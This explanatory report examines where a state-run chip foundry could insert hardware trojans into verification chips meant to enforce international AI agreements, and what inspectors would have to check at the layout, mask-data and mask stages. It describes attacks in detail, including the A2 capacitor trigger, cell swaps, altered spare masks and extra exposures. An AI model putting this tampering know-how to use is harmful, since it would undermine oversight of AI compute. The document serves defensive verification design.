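# Where a foundry could tamper with a chip, and what inspectors would have to watch

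## How a chip is made, and why a rival's foundry is hard to trust

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that alters its function, leaks its secrets or shortens its life. It is added during design or manufacture, and no software update can remove it. The opportunity arises because most companies that design chips do not own a modern plant. They send a finished design to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies, and receive chips that they can test but cannot easily look inside. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) trace the trust problem to this arrangement, in which the designer has to trust that the files arrived intact, that nobody tampered with masks or wafers on the way, and that the plant followed the layout and the process exactly.

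Rival states cannot rely on the commercial incentive that is enough to reassure many chip buyers, which is that a foundry would put its whole business at risk by cheating its customers. Suppose two rival states agree to limit what each may do with AI and want hardware to show that both are keeping to the limits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) sets out one such scheme, with narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that runs checks without exposing private data. A verification chip here is a chip whose readings or signatures both parties rely on. One candidate is the "guarantee processor" of the FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as an auxiliary processor that sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors every instruction and data transfer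 to and from an AI chip. If one state manufactures that processor, the other needs grounds to believe that the plant built the chip they designed together.

### From the design to the packaged chip

Engineers first describe, in something close to a programming language, what the chip should do at each tick of its clock. Software translates the description into a list of standard cells and the connections between them. Standard cells are ready-made blocks, such as an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, or a flip-flop, which stores one bit. More software places the cells and routes the wires, producing a layout file that contains the polygons for every layer of the chip, in the GDSII format or its successor, OASIS. The design house hands this file to the foundry, which develops the masks from it, according to HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*. Two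 states that had agreed on a verification chip could each keep a copy of the file and its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit.

The foundry has to alter the polygons before printing them. The features are so small that light blurs them, so software distorts the shapes in advance to make them come out right on the wafer. It also adds filler patterns and test structures, and usually sets several copies of the chip side by side in one exposure field, the area that a lithography machine prints in one exposure. The resulting mask data no longer matches the agreed layout polygon for polygon. This happens even when the foundry is honest, so a hash of the layout file can't be used to verify the mask data. A mask writer then draws each layer's pattern onto a mask, the plate through which the machine prints that layer. *Verifying International Agreements on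 AI* (2025) cites ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, as saying that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

Wafer processing starts with the transistors. The wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern plants, with room for hundreds of chips or more. The plant coats it with a light-sensitive resist, exposes the resist through a mask and washes part of it away. It then etches the bare areas or implants them with a dopant, an impurity that makes a region n-type or p-type (rich in mobile negative or positive charges). Transistors form where such regions meet. The plant strips the resist, cleans the wafer, sometimes adds a new film, and repeats the process with the next mask. At every step the tool follows a recipe, the stored settings for that step, such as temperature, time and dose. The layout file specifies where a dopant goes but does not include the dose.

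The plant then adds the wiring, in layers of metal lines joined by vertical plugs called vias. The whole process takes hundreds of steps over weeks or months. Along the way the plant measures process control monitors, which are test structures on the wafer that show whether the process stayed within limits. The finished transistors lie under all the wiring, and nobody can look at them closely without removing material from the front or back of the chip.

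The next step is wafer sort, an electrical test of every die (a single chip before packaging). Fine needles touch each die's contact pads, a tester runs its program, and a computer records which dies failed. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer apart. A packaging line, often in another plant and sometimes in another country, mounts the working dies on carriers, connects them and seals them. Even if no one has tampered with the wafer, someone on that line could put a different die in the package.

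### Trigger, payload and golden reference

Many trojans have two parts: a trigger, which is the condition that activates the trojan, and a payload, which is what it does once active. In a verification chip that signs a record of the work an AI chip has done, the trigger might be one particular 64-bit number in the incoming data, and the payload a false record with a valid signature. Finding this trigger by trial and error is impractical, because a tester who tried a billion numbers every second would need nearly 600 years to try all 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) of them. A different payload might leak the chip's signing key, which would let the chip's owner forge records without touching the chip again. Some trojans need no trigger at all, such as one that makes a component wear out early.

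The physical change can be very small. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small processor core, by swapping standard cells for others from the same library. The backdoor lets a program gain privileges that the processor should deny it. The swapped-in cells look the same as the originals in the electron-microscope images the team studied.

To find such a change, an inspector has to compare the chip with a golden reference, meaning a design file or a chip known to be clean. A clean chip is more convenient because the inspector can compare the two chips directly, including their electrical behaviour. But if the party under suspicion owns the only plant that makes the chip, there may be no clean chip, and the inspector has to use the agreed layout file instead. The inspector can check shapes and positions against that file, but not doping strength or film thickness, which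 depend on the plant's recipes.

### Who the adversary is

This section makes the generous assumption that the chip's design has no backdoors and that both states are satisfied of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking the claimed design for backdoors from checking that the manufactured hardware matches that design. If the design review missed a backdoor, no amount of diligence at the plant would make up for it.

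The assumption about the plant is that its owner and its government may both be malicious. Between them they control the file servers, the mask data, the recipes, the tools' logs, the test programs and the staff. They know the chip's full design and can study the inspection procedures before choosing an attack. They can also spend far more on a single batch of chips than any criminal would. They do not control the other party's copy of the layout file or the instruments that inspectors bring and guard themselves. Nor do they control which chips are tested if inspectors pick them at random and take them to their own laboratory. They want a chip that passes every agreed check but still gives false results, leaks information or fails when it suits them.

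Much of the published work on detection assumes an attacker weaker than a fully malicious foundry, and Dorschel and colleagues say so more openly than most. They too start from a clean design. Their attacker is an interceptor who alters the layout file in transit, an intruder in the foundry's file storage, or a single employee with access to intermediate files. This attacker can only replace one standard cell with another from the same library, and the rest of the plant then manufactures the altered file in good faith. The team excludes a fully malicious foundry because it has almost arbitrary control over the silicon, from subtle doping changes to large changes of layout, and "If the attacker model is essentially unrestricted, no practical defenses are feasible."

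That sentence affects how to read nearly all the evidence on the subject. Demonstrated attacks apply fully to the treaty case, because a state-run plant can do whatever a lone employee can. Detection results transfer poorly, because a method that caught every exchanged cell in an experiment caught only one kind of change, and the plant's owner can choose another. Dorschel and colleagues exclude attackers who alter processing parameters, mask alignment or mask features that no cell exchange could produce, partly because such attacks often require noticeable departures from normal practice or wider collusion. That is a fair reason in an honest plant, but in a plant run by the adversary, the staff who would have noticed are under orders, which leaves only the inspector to notice the tampering.

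"Unrestricted" in that sentence describes a plant that nobody watches, since the defender in the study has pictures of finished chips but nobody inside the plant. An agreement can change that, so the sentence does not prove that verification cannot work. If inspectors are on the floor, seal the equipment and choose which chips to examine, the plant has fewer ways to tamper, or at least an attack needs more people and more improvisation. A treaty also does not need certainty about every chip. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says that verification must catch defectors quickly and reliably, since states that expect to get away with cheating are much more likely to try. How far inspectors can restrict a foundry varies by production stage.

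Past cases offer little help in judging how likely any of this is. Researchers created the trojans in the work above. An earlier team made the cell exchanges in the image collection that Dorschel and colleagues analysed as stand-ins to test detection, and the Ibex backdoor is a demonstration. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute, places the risk of hardware trojans mainly in design and manufacturing, but that is a judgement about where tampering is possible, not how often it happens. A foundry's trojan would become public knowledge only if a buyer picked an affected chip, took it apart under a microscope, recognised the change, ruled out an ordinary manufacturing fault and announced the finding. An intelligence service might prefer to keep it secret. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that foundries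 haven't tampered with chips. It would also be evidence about commercial production, where a foundry has customers to lose, whereas a state that makes the chip its rival relies on has a much stronger motive to tamper.

### What proposals for AI agreements ask of inspectors

Sending inspectors into chip plants is a well-established idea in writing on AI agreements, mostly as a way to count chips. Baker's appendix on chip accounts, which is explicitly an illustration and not a policy suggestion, has inspectors look for under-reported production, secret rooms and undeclared machines. They would put instruments on the production machines or their power supply, check what the plant buys, and continuously monitor the perimeter and its gates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area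 or its number of lithography machines. These are sensible ways to find out how many chips leave a building, but they would not detect a plant substituting bad verification chips for good ones, one for one.

The proposals cover much more briefly how to check that the chips are what they should be. Baker suggests that inspectors pick random chips at data centres and storage sites, including soon after production, and verify that nobody has tampered with them. Baker warns in a footnote that inspecting the chip-making machines themselves might be significantly harder, more disruptive and more worrying for trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues would let inspectors examine a sample of chips, "potentially midway through production", to check that they have the required mechanisms. This is promising because later layers hide features that are visible on a half-finished wafer, but they do not say at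 which point in production to take the sample. The only entry for chip plants in their table of evasion techniques is hidden manufacturing capacity, and the table does not include tampering with the chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, address the problem more directly, warning that a state might subvert the governance mechanisms during chip production, for example by implementing a backdoor. They propose physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs (chip plants), using human inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees, along with a joint evaluation of the chip design and tests on a small number of randomly selected chips. A small group of experts from each country might do this work under strict information security. They rate the monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year. That seems right for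 getting inspectors and cameras into the fabs, since by their count fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. But the proposal doesn't name a production stage for the inspectors and cameras to watch.

Later texts name more places to inspect but don't specify how to inspect them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes verification that new AI chips carry their governance mechanisms to specification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would monitor chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, but it leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Its commentary cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and in some cases x-ray, large vehicles leaving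 a former missile plant. The commentary acknowledges that chips differ because their function is hard to tell from the outside.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) addresses the manufacturing question directly. It covers threats from design through manufacturing and finds that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest assurance for the chips whose subversion would do the most damage, and verification by neutral third parties. The US military grades its own purchases in a similar way. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* sets three levels of assurance according to the national impact of a system's failure or subversion and the component's importance to that system. In August 2026 the agency added a threat catalogue for custom chips. A chip used for verification between rivals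 would need the highest level of assurance on any such scale.

Some researchers go further and try to do without chips that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite Ilhan and colleagues on the range of attacks, from changes in doping to the substitution of a whole die in the package, and design their device so that neither side has to rule them out. The device taps the links between a data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, copies the light on the line that carries the hashes to the verifier, so the data centre's operator can confirm with its own equipment that nothing else is leaving on that line. Where the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly by a protocol that works like a coin flip. *A system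 overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes the same approach, in which inspectors check that the devices are wired and installed correctly and nobody has to examine silicon in depth.

If this works, it is the better answer wherever it applies, because it avoids relying on a suspect foundry. But the taps only make it harder for a state to get the results of secret computations out of a data centre; they do not directly stop the computations. The scheme also requires physical monitoring of the site, and it sends the recorded data to a separate verification facility whose security the paper leaves to other work. Chips that must report on themselves where no inspector is present, for instance to prove their location, still need hardware that both sides trust.

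Scher and Thiergart observe that, for those uses, the secure processor used for verification can be far less powerful than the AI chip next to it, and therefore simpler. A simple chip can be made with an older process that has larger features and fewer layers, so the foundry has fewer places to hide a change and the inspector has fewer steps to follow.

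## From the design file to mask data

Even an honest foundry has to edit the layout file, and this is the first chance to tamper with the chip. According to *Fab Forensics* (Bloom, Narahari and Simha, 2010), engineers make these edits on workstations, where software also converts the edited file into the format of the machine that prints the masks. Anyone at those workstations could add a circuit. The plant's routine mask inspection would probably miss it, because that inspection checks the mask against the data, which would already include the circuit.

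### What an honest foundry changes

Part of the layout may be missing when the designers send it. They often place a memory or a standard cell knowing only its outline and the position of its connections, because the company that owns the block keeps the inside secret, and the plant merges in the full polygons later. Two states that approved such a file would not have seen the inside of those blocks. This edit is the easiest to eliminate, because the states can refuse to approve anything until they have the polygons of every block.

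The plant also needs fill, which is small unconnected pieces of metal that software scatters through the gaps in the design. The plant polishes the wafer flat after many of the layers, and without fill, a region with little metal would polish at a different rate from a crowded one. A designer who has the plant's density rules can add the fill before sending the file out, which again lets both states approve it in advance.

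Optical proximity correction is harder to deal with. Plants print many layers with 193-nanometre ultraviolet light, and the features are often much smaller than that wavelength. If the mask copied the layout exactly, square corners would print round, the ends of lines would pull back, and a line's width would depend on how close its neighbours were. Software therefore simulates how a pattern will print, compares the result with the layout, moves each piece of edge a few nanometres in or out, and repeats until the simulated shape is close enough. The corrected lines have bumps along their sides and wide heads at their ends. Isolated lines also get thin companion bars that help them print but are too narrow to print themselves. Two copies of the same standard cell can receive different corrections because they have different neighbours.

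Finally, the software cuts every shape into the simple pieces that a mask writer accepts, mostly rectangles and trapezoids. On the densest layers, the plant may also have to split the shapes between two or more masks, because a single exposure cannot print lines so close together.

Inspectors have to compare the geometry of the files rather than their hashes. One legitimate fill square would cause a hash mismatch just as a complete backdoor would, and hashes can also differ when the pattern is unchanged. For example, if the software cuts an L-shaped polygon into two rectangles, they cover exactly the same area, but the file contains different bytes. Ordinary chip-design software can compare the geometry by overlaying two files and listing every spot that one covers and the other doesn't. The overlay ignores how the software cut the shapes, and inspectors can also exclude the merged blocks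 and the fill if the states approved them in advance. The optical correction would still show up, because it moves nearly every edge in the chip by an amount that depends on the plant's lenses and chemicals.

### A2, a trojan in the gaps

The clearest demonstration of what somebody could add at this stage is *A2* (2016), in which Yang, Hicks and colleagues describe a processor they had manufactured with a trojan inside. The trojan's trigger was designed so that ordinary use would never set it off. A digital circuit can do that by counting rare events, but a counter takes dozens of gates, so they used a capacitor instead. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge moves into the capacitor, and between switches the charge leaks away. The capacitor stays nearly empty unless the wire switches many times in quick succession, which pushes the voltage past a threshold and makes an added gate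 force one flip-flop to the value the attacker wants.

In the team's simpler version, the wire signals a division by zero, and the flip-flop determines whether a program runs as an ordinary user or with full control of the processor. The trigger went off after about 7 to 14 switches on average, depending on the version and the switching rate, and reset itself within microseconds. In a verification chip, the flip-flop might control whether the signing key can leave its store.

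The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, roughly the size of one large flip-flop. The 65 nm chip covers 2.1 square millimetres. The team reports that the trojan takes up less than 0.08% of the chip, and the dimensions given here put the trigger alone at less than 0.001%. A digital version of the trigger, with a counter, needed 91 cells and about thirty times the area.

Yang and colleagues tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Each chip contained the simple trigger and a two-stage one that responds to activity on two wires, and both worked every time. Five programs from MiBench, a standard suite for small processors, set off neither trigger at any temperature. This is not very surprising, because the team had picked wires that ordinary programs hardly use. A tester who happened to run long strings of divisions by zero would have set off the simple trigger. But the tester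 would have to guess the right wire, and about 3% of the processor's wires had almost no activity during a benchmark run. The tester would also have to notice that something had happened, and most software runs the same with or without full control of the processor. Measuring power wouldn't help either, because the trigger draws at most half a microwatt in a chip that draws between 6 and 24 milliwatts. The measurements suggest that an attacker could even tune the trigger to work only in the cold, so that tests at room temperature would miss it.

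In the study's threat model, the attacker has only the layout file and must work out from the polygons what each wire does. The team already knew this because they had produced the layout themselves, and they acknowledge that a foundry would find this step harder. An agreement between states removes the difficulty, because the foundry's government helps approve the design.

A2 leaves a clear trace in the layout. The filler cells (functionless blocks that design software puts in the gaps) are missing where the trojan sits. The flip-flop's reset wire is cut, with an extra gate inserted. New wires run from the tapped wire to the capacitor and on to the flip-flop, some of them detouring around existing wires or switching to another layer. Yang and colleagues argue that visual inspection is unlikely to find the added gate, even with an electron microscope, because it looks almost identical to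 all the others. That is true for inspectors searching for a gate that looks odd, but if they overlay the chip on its approved layout, they only have to notice a gate where there should be filler. In work announced by IACR (2022), the cryptology research association, a team tried this kind of comparison on four chips from 90 down to 28 nm. Overlaying the mask data on the layout would reveal the same gate before the plant made any wafers, provided the inspectors could tell it apart from the plant's legitimate edits.

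### Signatures and logs

Signing the files is the cheapest precaution. If each party signs what it hands on, nobody can replace a file along the way without breaking the signature, which protects against the interceptor and the storage intruder in Dorschel and colleagues' study. Signing doesn't catch a plant that alters the data and then signs the altered version, but it does commit the plant to one set of mask data. Inspectors need that commitment because checking a file is of little use if the plant can write a different one onto the mask.

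Bloom and colleagues go further and propose logging every edit to the layout. Each workstation that handles it contains a trusted platform module, a small security chip that can hash data and sign the result. The module first checks that nobody has replaced the logging software. That software then records each edit with the user's login, the location and the time. The signed record goes back to the design house, which can compare it with the original file. The computer that converts the layout into mask patterns adds a digest, a short summary of the geometry, and the mask printer adds a serial number for the production run. The plant then puts the record on the chip, either as a pattern in an unused area or in a register that anyone can read through a pin. They estimate that three log entries would need 936 transistors per mask.

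The scheme depends on trusting the fab owner, which rival states cannot do. It is designed to stop a corrupt employee who can load software onto a workstation but will not open its case.

A lot would have to change. The other party would have to supply the security hardware, or build it jointly, and seal it against an owner who has every tool needed to open it. Bloom and colleagues note that the modules do not resist physical attack. In their version the plant supplies the hash of the genuine editing program, but here both states would need to get the program from its vendor and compute the hash themselves. The design house relies on the owner's help to decide whether an edit is malicious, so inspectors would need the plant's rules and their own people to interpret them. Printing the record on the chip would prove little, because a plant that makes a tampered mask can copy the correct record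 onto it.

Even then, a log covers only the machines that keep one. A plant could prepare a second set of mask data on a spare workstation in another building while its logs for the first set showed nothing wrong. The part of the scheme worth keeping is that every edit goes back to the other side. With all the edits, the other side could almost redo the whole job itself.

### Recomputing and simulating the mask data

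In a joint rerun, each state prepares the mask data on its own computers from the approved layout, using the same software version and settings. If the process is exactly repeatable, the two results match to the last bit. Inspectors can then use the hash again, because they are comparing mask data with mask data, and nobody has to watch the plant's workstations. Exact repeatability may take some work, because software that spreads a job over many processors can write out the shapes in a different order each time or round a coordinate differently. The plant's engineers would also have to put every manual fix into a script that both sides can run.

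The settings for optical correction are a bigger problem because they amount to a program, which could include an instruction to add a few shapes at one spot. Both states would run it, produce the same trojan and get matching hashes. A rerun proves only that the mask data follows from the inputs, so somebody still has to read the inputs.

Simulation avoids this because it works however the plant produced its data. Inspectors take the finished mask data, compute the pattern it would print on the wafer, and overlay that pattern on the agreed layout. Printed corners are always slightly rounded, so inspectors have to allow a tolerance of perhaps a few nanometres. A2 should fail this test badly, because it needs a capacitor, a gate and several wires where the agreed layout has filler or nothing, and its circuit is six micrometres long, far larger than any tolerance for rounded corners. A swapped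 standard cell should also show up, as long as the comparison includes every layer.

A wire that is within the tolerance but slightly too thin in one place may wear out years early, and inspectors would need an accurate model of the plant's process to tell this thinning from ordinary variation. The simulation also assumes particular exposure settings, and the plant could use different ones during production.

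The simulation's accuracy depends on what the foundry is willing to disclose. The optics are largely textbook physics, but the model of how the plant's resist and etching behave is secret. The foundry's engineers have fitted it to measurements from many test wafers, and it could save a competitor a good deal of work. Foundries restrict access even to commercial design kits, which are much less sensitive because they hold rules and cell libraries that paying customers receive anyway. When Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) organised a public contest on 7 nm layouts, described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, they chose an academic design kit because only a freely accessible one let them open the contest to everybody. A leading foundry seems unlikely to give a rival state its resist and etching models.

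The prospects are better for a simple verification chip on an older process, because the models are worth less commercially and a government that wants the agreement can order or pay the plant to release them. The two sides could also load the models into a jointly inspected computer at the plant that outputs only a hash and a list of mismatches. If that fails, inspectors can run a rough simulation with public optics and their own resist model. It would miss the thin wire but should still find an added circuit, so it is a reasonable minimum to ask for.

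### Hardening the layout

Designers can also leave a trojan less room. A typical layout fills only 60 to 70% of the sites where cells can go, because the wiring needs space, and a 45 nm version of the A2 trojan takes up 20 sites. Ordinary filler doesn't help, since a foundry can remove it without changing how the chip works. The gaps have to contain working logic whose removal a test would detect. Trippel, Shin and colleagues, in *ICAS* (2020), measured the effect of such defences on more than 60 layouts. Denser packing removed many large gaps but never all of them. Some defences didn't help, and others reduced the number of distinct ways to insert a trojan but still left between tens and thousands.

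A trojan also has to connect to the chip's wiring. In *T-TER* (2023), Trippel, Shin and colleagues surround the most sensitive wires with guard wires so that nothing else can touch them. If the foundry deletes a guard wire, a simple test shows that current no longer flows along it. If it moves the guard wires elsewhere, the electrical interference between them and the protected wires changes. The stealthiest option is to bend a guard wire just far enough to reach the wire it protects. To detect this, the team proposes sending a fast pulse down the guard wire and timing the reflections, which change if the wire is longer or has an extra bend. In layouts for a 45 nm process, the guard wires covered every exposed surface of the chosen wires, and they increased power use and reduced speed by less than 1%.

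The defence is designed for an attacker with limited time. Trippel and colleagues put normal manufacturing time at about three months, and they exclude an attacker with unlimited time who reverse-engineers the design from the layout, adds a trojan and lays out the whole chip again. A state-run plant already has the design and has a say in the delivery date, so it could produce a new layout whose guard wires give all the right readings. But that layout would differ from the agreed one almost everywhere, so any comparison of their geometry would reveal the change immediately.

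In a contest run by Knechtel and colleagues, four teams with a total of 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours hardening the layouts of six cryptographic circuits, and three attackers tried to insert 36 different trojans. The contest rules banned filler. In their best layouts, the defenders packed most of the circuits to more than 90% density, and they made many insertions fail. But the attackers' most aggressive method, which lets the software move existing cells out of the way, got every trojan into every protected layout, though most of these insertions broke manufacturing rules somewhere. For one circuit, the winning team had eliminated every stretch of 20 or more free sites, but a trojan that leaks data still went in without breaking any manufacturing rules.

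After the contest, the attackers refined their methods and tried repairing the remaining errors by hand. They estimate that about 84% of attempts could then end with no violations. The automated part took tens of minutes per attempt, so a foundry on a tight schedule would have time for it.

Nobody manufactured these chips, and the attackers did not design their trojans to escape later testing, so the contest is weak evidence of how many that testing would have caught. On the other hand, the contest penalized attackers for breaking manufacturing rules because a normal foundry would probably reject the layout. A state-run foundry would have written the rules itself and would know which ones it could safely bend.

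Before inserting anything, the attackers also removed buffers and shrank oversized gates that the defenders might have added to take up space. *TroLLoc* (2024), a proposal for hardening layouts, describes attacks on the defence itself as a key challenge that earlier work does not meet, and notes that the designer gets only one chance to protect the layout. A tightly packed layout is still useful because it forces the plant to shift approved cells to make room for a trojan. Even a small trojan then disturbs many more polygons, which gives inspectors more to find when they compare the data with the agreed layout.

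### Splitting the work between two plants

Split fabrication divides the chip between two plants. An advanced plant makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest layers of wiring, and a second plant, which the customer trusts, adds the rest of the wiring on top. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea to a white paper sent to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, around 2006. It reports that researchers have made working chips this way with almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5%. Split fabrication is awkward to organise because the layers from the two plants must line up, and two foundries with compatible processes must agree to work on the same wafers.

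The method is meant to keep the first plant from knowing which transistors to attack, by hiding most of the connections that determine what they do. The plant can guess some of these connections, because design software tends to put connected cells close together. Published attempts range from marginal success to near-perfect recovery. An attacker who has the netlist, the full list of cells and connections, hardly needs to guess, and Perez and Pagliarini write that this "completely nullifies" the protection. In an agreement between rivals, both states have the netlist, since neither would accept a chip whose design it had not seen.

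One variant, called k-security, assumes the attacker has the netlist. *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (2019) describes it and credits it to Imeson and colleagues. The designers move enough wires to the second plant that each sensitive group of transistors is one of at least k groups that look the same. The attacker knows what the circuit does but not which group does it, so a single trojan hits its target with a probability of 1/k. If k is 10, tampering with all ten groups would be sure to hit the target, but it could make detection up to ten times as likely.

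This works only while the first plant has not seen the upper wiring, but two states that share the complete layout file have both seen it. In principle, the state that does not own the first plant could keep the wiring secret until the transistor layers are finished. It would prepare several wirings that all produce the same circuit, choose one at random, and hand over only its hash. Once the wiring was revealed, the other state could check it against the agreed netlist and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. This is speculative, and it would add a good deal of design work to a chip that is supposed to be simple.

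Splitting has another benefit that does not depend on secrecy. A plant that makes only wiring cannot add a transistor, and a plant that makes only transistors cannot run a wire across the chip to its trojan. The cut has to come very low to get the full benefit. If the first plant also makes several layers of wiring, it can build all of A2, because the capacitor and the flip-flop both sit in its half. Yang and colleagues think that a cut at the lowest metal layer might stop their attack, but they knew of no chip made that way. Standard cells typically use two metal layers and memories four or five, according to Perez and Pagliarini, so designers would have to redraw both. If the other state owns the second plant, each side has to worry about half a chip, and inspectors have to watch two plants.

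## Making, storing and loading the masks

A mask is one of the few things in a chip plant that an inspector can pick up and check completely. It is a quartz plate about 15 centimetres square that weighs around 320 grams and contains no software. Even if two states have agreed on the mask data, inspectors have to establish that each mask carries the agreed pattern and that the plant exposes the wafers with those masks and no others. A measuring machine can verify the pattern, but it is harder to know which masks the plant uses.

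### From blank plate to exposure tool

Mask making starts with a blank, a polished quartz plate with a thin opaque film and a coat of resist. A mask writer draws the pattern into the resist with an electron beam or a laser. The mask shop develops the resist, etches the film, checks the result against the customer's data and repairs any defects. It then cleans the plate and fits a pellicle, a transparent membrane that sits a few millimetres above the pattern and keeps dust out of focus. The shop inspects the mask a final time before shipping it. This is the order of work in Photronics' *Form 10-K*, the annual report of a large American mask maker.

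The chip plant keeps each mask in a protective pod in an automated store. When a batch of wafers is ready for it, a transport system takes the mask to the lithography machine, or scanner, which projects the pattern onto each wafer about a hundred times, at a quarter of its size. The light and leftover chemicals gradually form a haze on the mask, so the plant has to reinspect it periodically, which engineers call requalification. *Reticle Qualification*, from the American inspection-machine maker KLA, describes a second check, in which the plant looks at printed wafers for defects that repeat in the same place. The plant has to clean a dirty mask, which can mean removing the pellicle and fitting a new one. Masks also wear out, and AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update* describes efforts to make them last longer before the plant must repair or replace them. Each of these routine events gives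 someone a legitimate reason to open a pod or bring in a new mask.

An older process that would suit a verification chip needs roughly 20 to 30 masks, according to WikiChip's *mask count*. Estimates for the 5 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, range from 70 masks (SemiWiki) to 81 (TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*).

The most advanced masks, for printing with extreme ultraviolet light, take 14 to 18 hours each to write, according to a Samsung talk summarised in *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* (Peters and Stolberg, 2023). Older masks are quicker to write. Laser machines write most of the world's masks, as Semiconductor Digest reports, and Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first few masks of a set within 24 hours of receiving the data.

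*Source performance metrics for EUV mask inspection* (Juschkin, Wack and Westphal, 2020) assumes that a machine takes five hours to inspect a mask and records 20 to 30 trillion pixels in that time. At that speed, one machine could inspect 30 masks in a little over six days and 80 masks in about 17. Masks for an older process should take less time because their larger features can be inspected with larger pixels, and doubling the width of a pixel cuts the number needed to a quarter. Inspectors could therefore examine every mask in full, which nobody could do with every chip.

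### Comparing a mask with its neighbours or with a file

An inspection machine photographs the mask piece by piece and compares each picture with a reference. *Method and apparatus for database-assisted requalification reticle inspection* (Yiin, Iyer and Shi, 2017) explains that the reference comes either from the design data or from a neighbouring copy of the chip on the same mask. Comparing neighbouring copies is convenient because it doesn't require the design data, and it can reveal a speck of dust on one copy. But if somebody has added the same circuit to every copy, the copies still match and the machine doesn't detect the change. If the mask holds only one large chip, a plant without the design data can only compare repeated cells inside that chip.

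Comparing the mask with a file easily reveals the added circuit. The trigger of the A2 trojan is 6.4 micrometres long on the wafer, so it would be about 26 micrometres long on the mask. Juschkin and colleagues model the detection of defects 26 nanometres across, a thousandth of that length. The inspection machine can therefore detect the trigger, provided that the file is the right one and the machine's results have not been falsified.

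Getting the right file need not disrupt normal business. Compugraphics, another mask maker, encourages customers to approve the final data before it makes the mask, and according to its *Verifying Your Data*, it prefers to send them that data as an OASIS file. Two states could each check and keep such a file, but they would also need the plant's rules for generating the layers that nobody draws. In *Mask Layer Numbering*, from the public GF180MCU design kit for a 180 nm process, five of the first eleven masks come from software-generated layers. Until somebody applies the rules, the agreed layout has no polygons to compare with these masks.

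The plant may object that the final data reveals its optical corrections. Yiin and colleagues offer a partial answer. The full data for one mask can run to terabytes, so to make file comparison practical in chip plants, they reduce it to a greyscale picture and some maps that total less than about 200 gigabytes. The picture is too coarse to show the exact size of the corrections but sharp enough to show defects. Two states could make the picture on a jointly guarded computer and release only that.

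One of those maps marks the assist features, which are bars too thin to print, so that the machine can tolerate larger differences there and raise fewer false alarms. A plant that drew the map itself could mark the site of a trojan as an assist feature. Inspectors should generate the map from the approved data, or do without it and accept more false alarms.

### Ways to tamper

The most direct attack is to write the mask from altered data. An inspection will expose the change if it compares the whole mask with the approved file rather than the altered one.

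Mask repair offers a later opportunity to tamper. Repair machines remove stray bits of film or deposit missing ones, and they can join two wires or cut one in the same way. Adding something like A2 would take matching changes on several masks, but disabling an alarm might take a change to only one. Repair also comes after the mask shop's first inspection, so an inspector who attended only that one would approve the mask before the change. Juschkin and colleagues show further inspections after repair, after the pellicle goes on and on arrival at the chip plant. Inspectors who can attend only one should choose the one after the pellicle goes on, then seal the mask immediately. They would need to inspect it again after any later cleaning or repair. KLA sells machines that can inspect conventional masks through the pellicle.

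The plant could also alter just one copy of the chip on a mask. An exposure field measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres, so it fits about 30 copies of a 25-square-millimetre chip. If one copy contains a trojan, so do about 3% of the finished chips, and a small random sample would probably miss them. But the altered copy differs from all its neighbours on the mask, so even the plant's routine comparison would reveal it. Altering every copy would prevent that comparison from detecting the trojan, but then any chip an inspector takes apart would contain it.

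A plant that expects a thorough inspection would make altered copies of one or two masks and use them to print some of the wafers, while the approved masks stayed in storage. A state could afford this. SemiAnalysis puts a complete set of masks at hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes from 90 to 45 nm and up to about $40 million at the leading edge, and the plant would need only the masks it wanted to change. Inspectors who checked the approved masks before and after production would find nothing wrong. The evidence would be on the wafers, in the movements of the altered masks, and in the scanner's records if the plant had not edited them.

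An extra exposure is harder still to catch. The plant exposes a wafer with the genuine mask and then, before developing the resist, exposes it again with another one. In the most common type of resist, the exposed areas wash away during development, so the second exposure can only open more areas. Depending on the layer, this lets the plant cut a wire, add a connection or implant a dopant where the design has none. To add shapes that one extra exposure can't produce, the plant could repeat the cycle of coating, exposing and etching. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* puts the speed of conventional ultraviolet scanners at 300 wafers an hour. At that speed, an extra exposure of a 25-wafer batch takes five minutes, plus the time to change masks.

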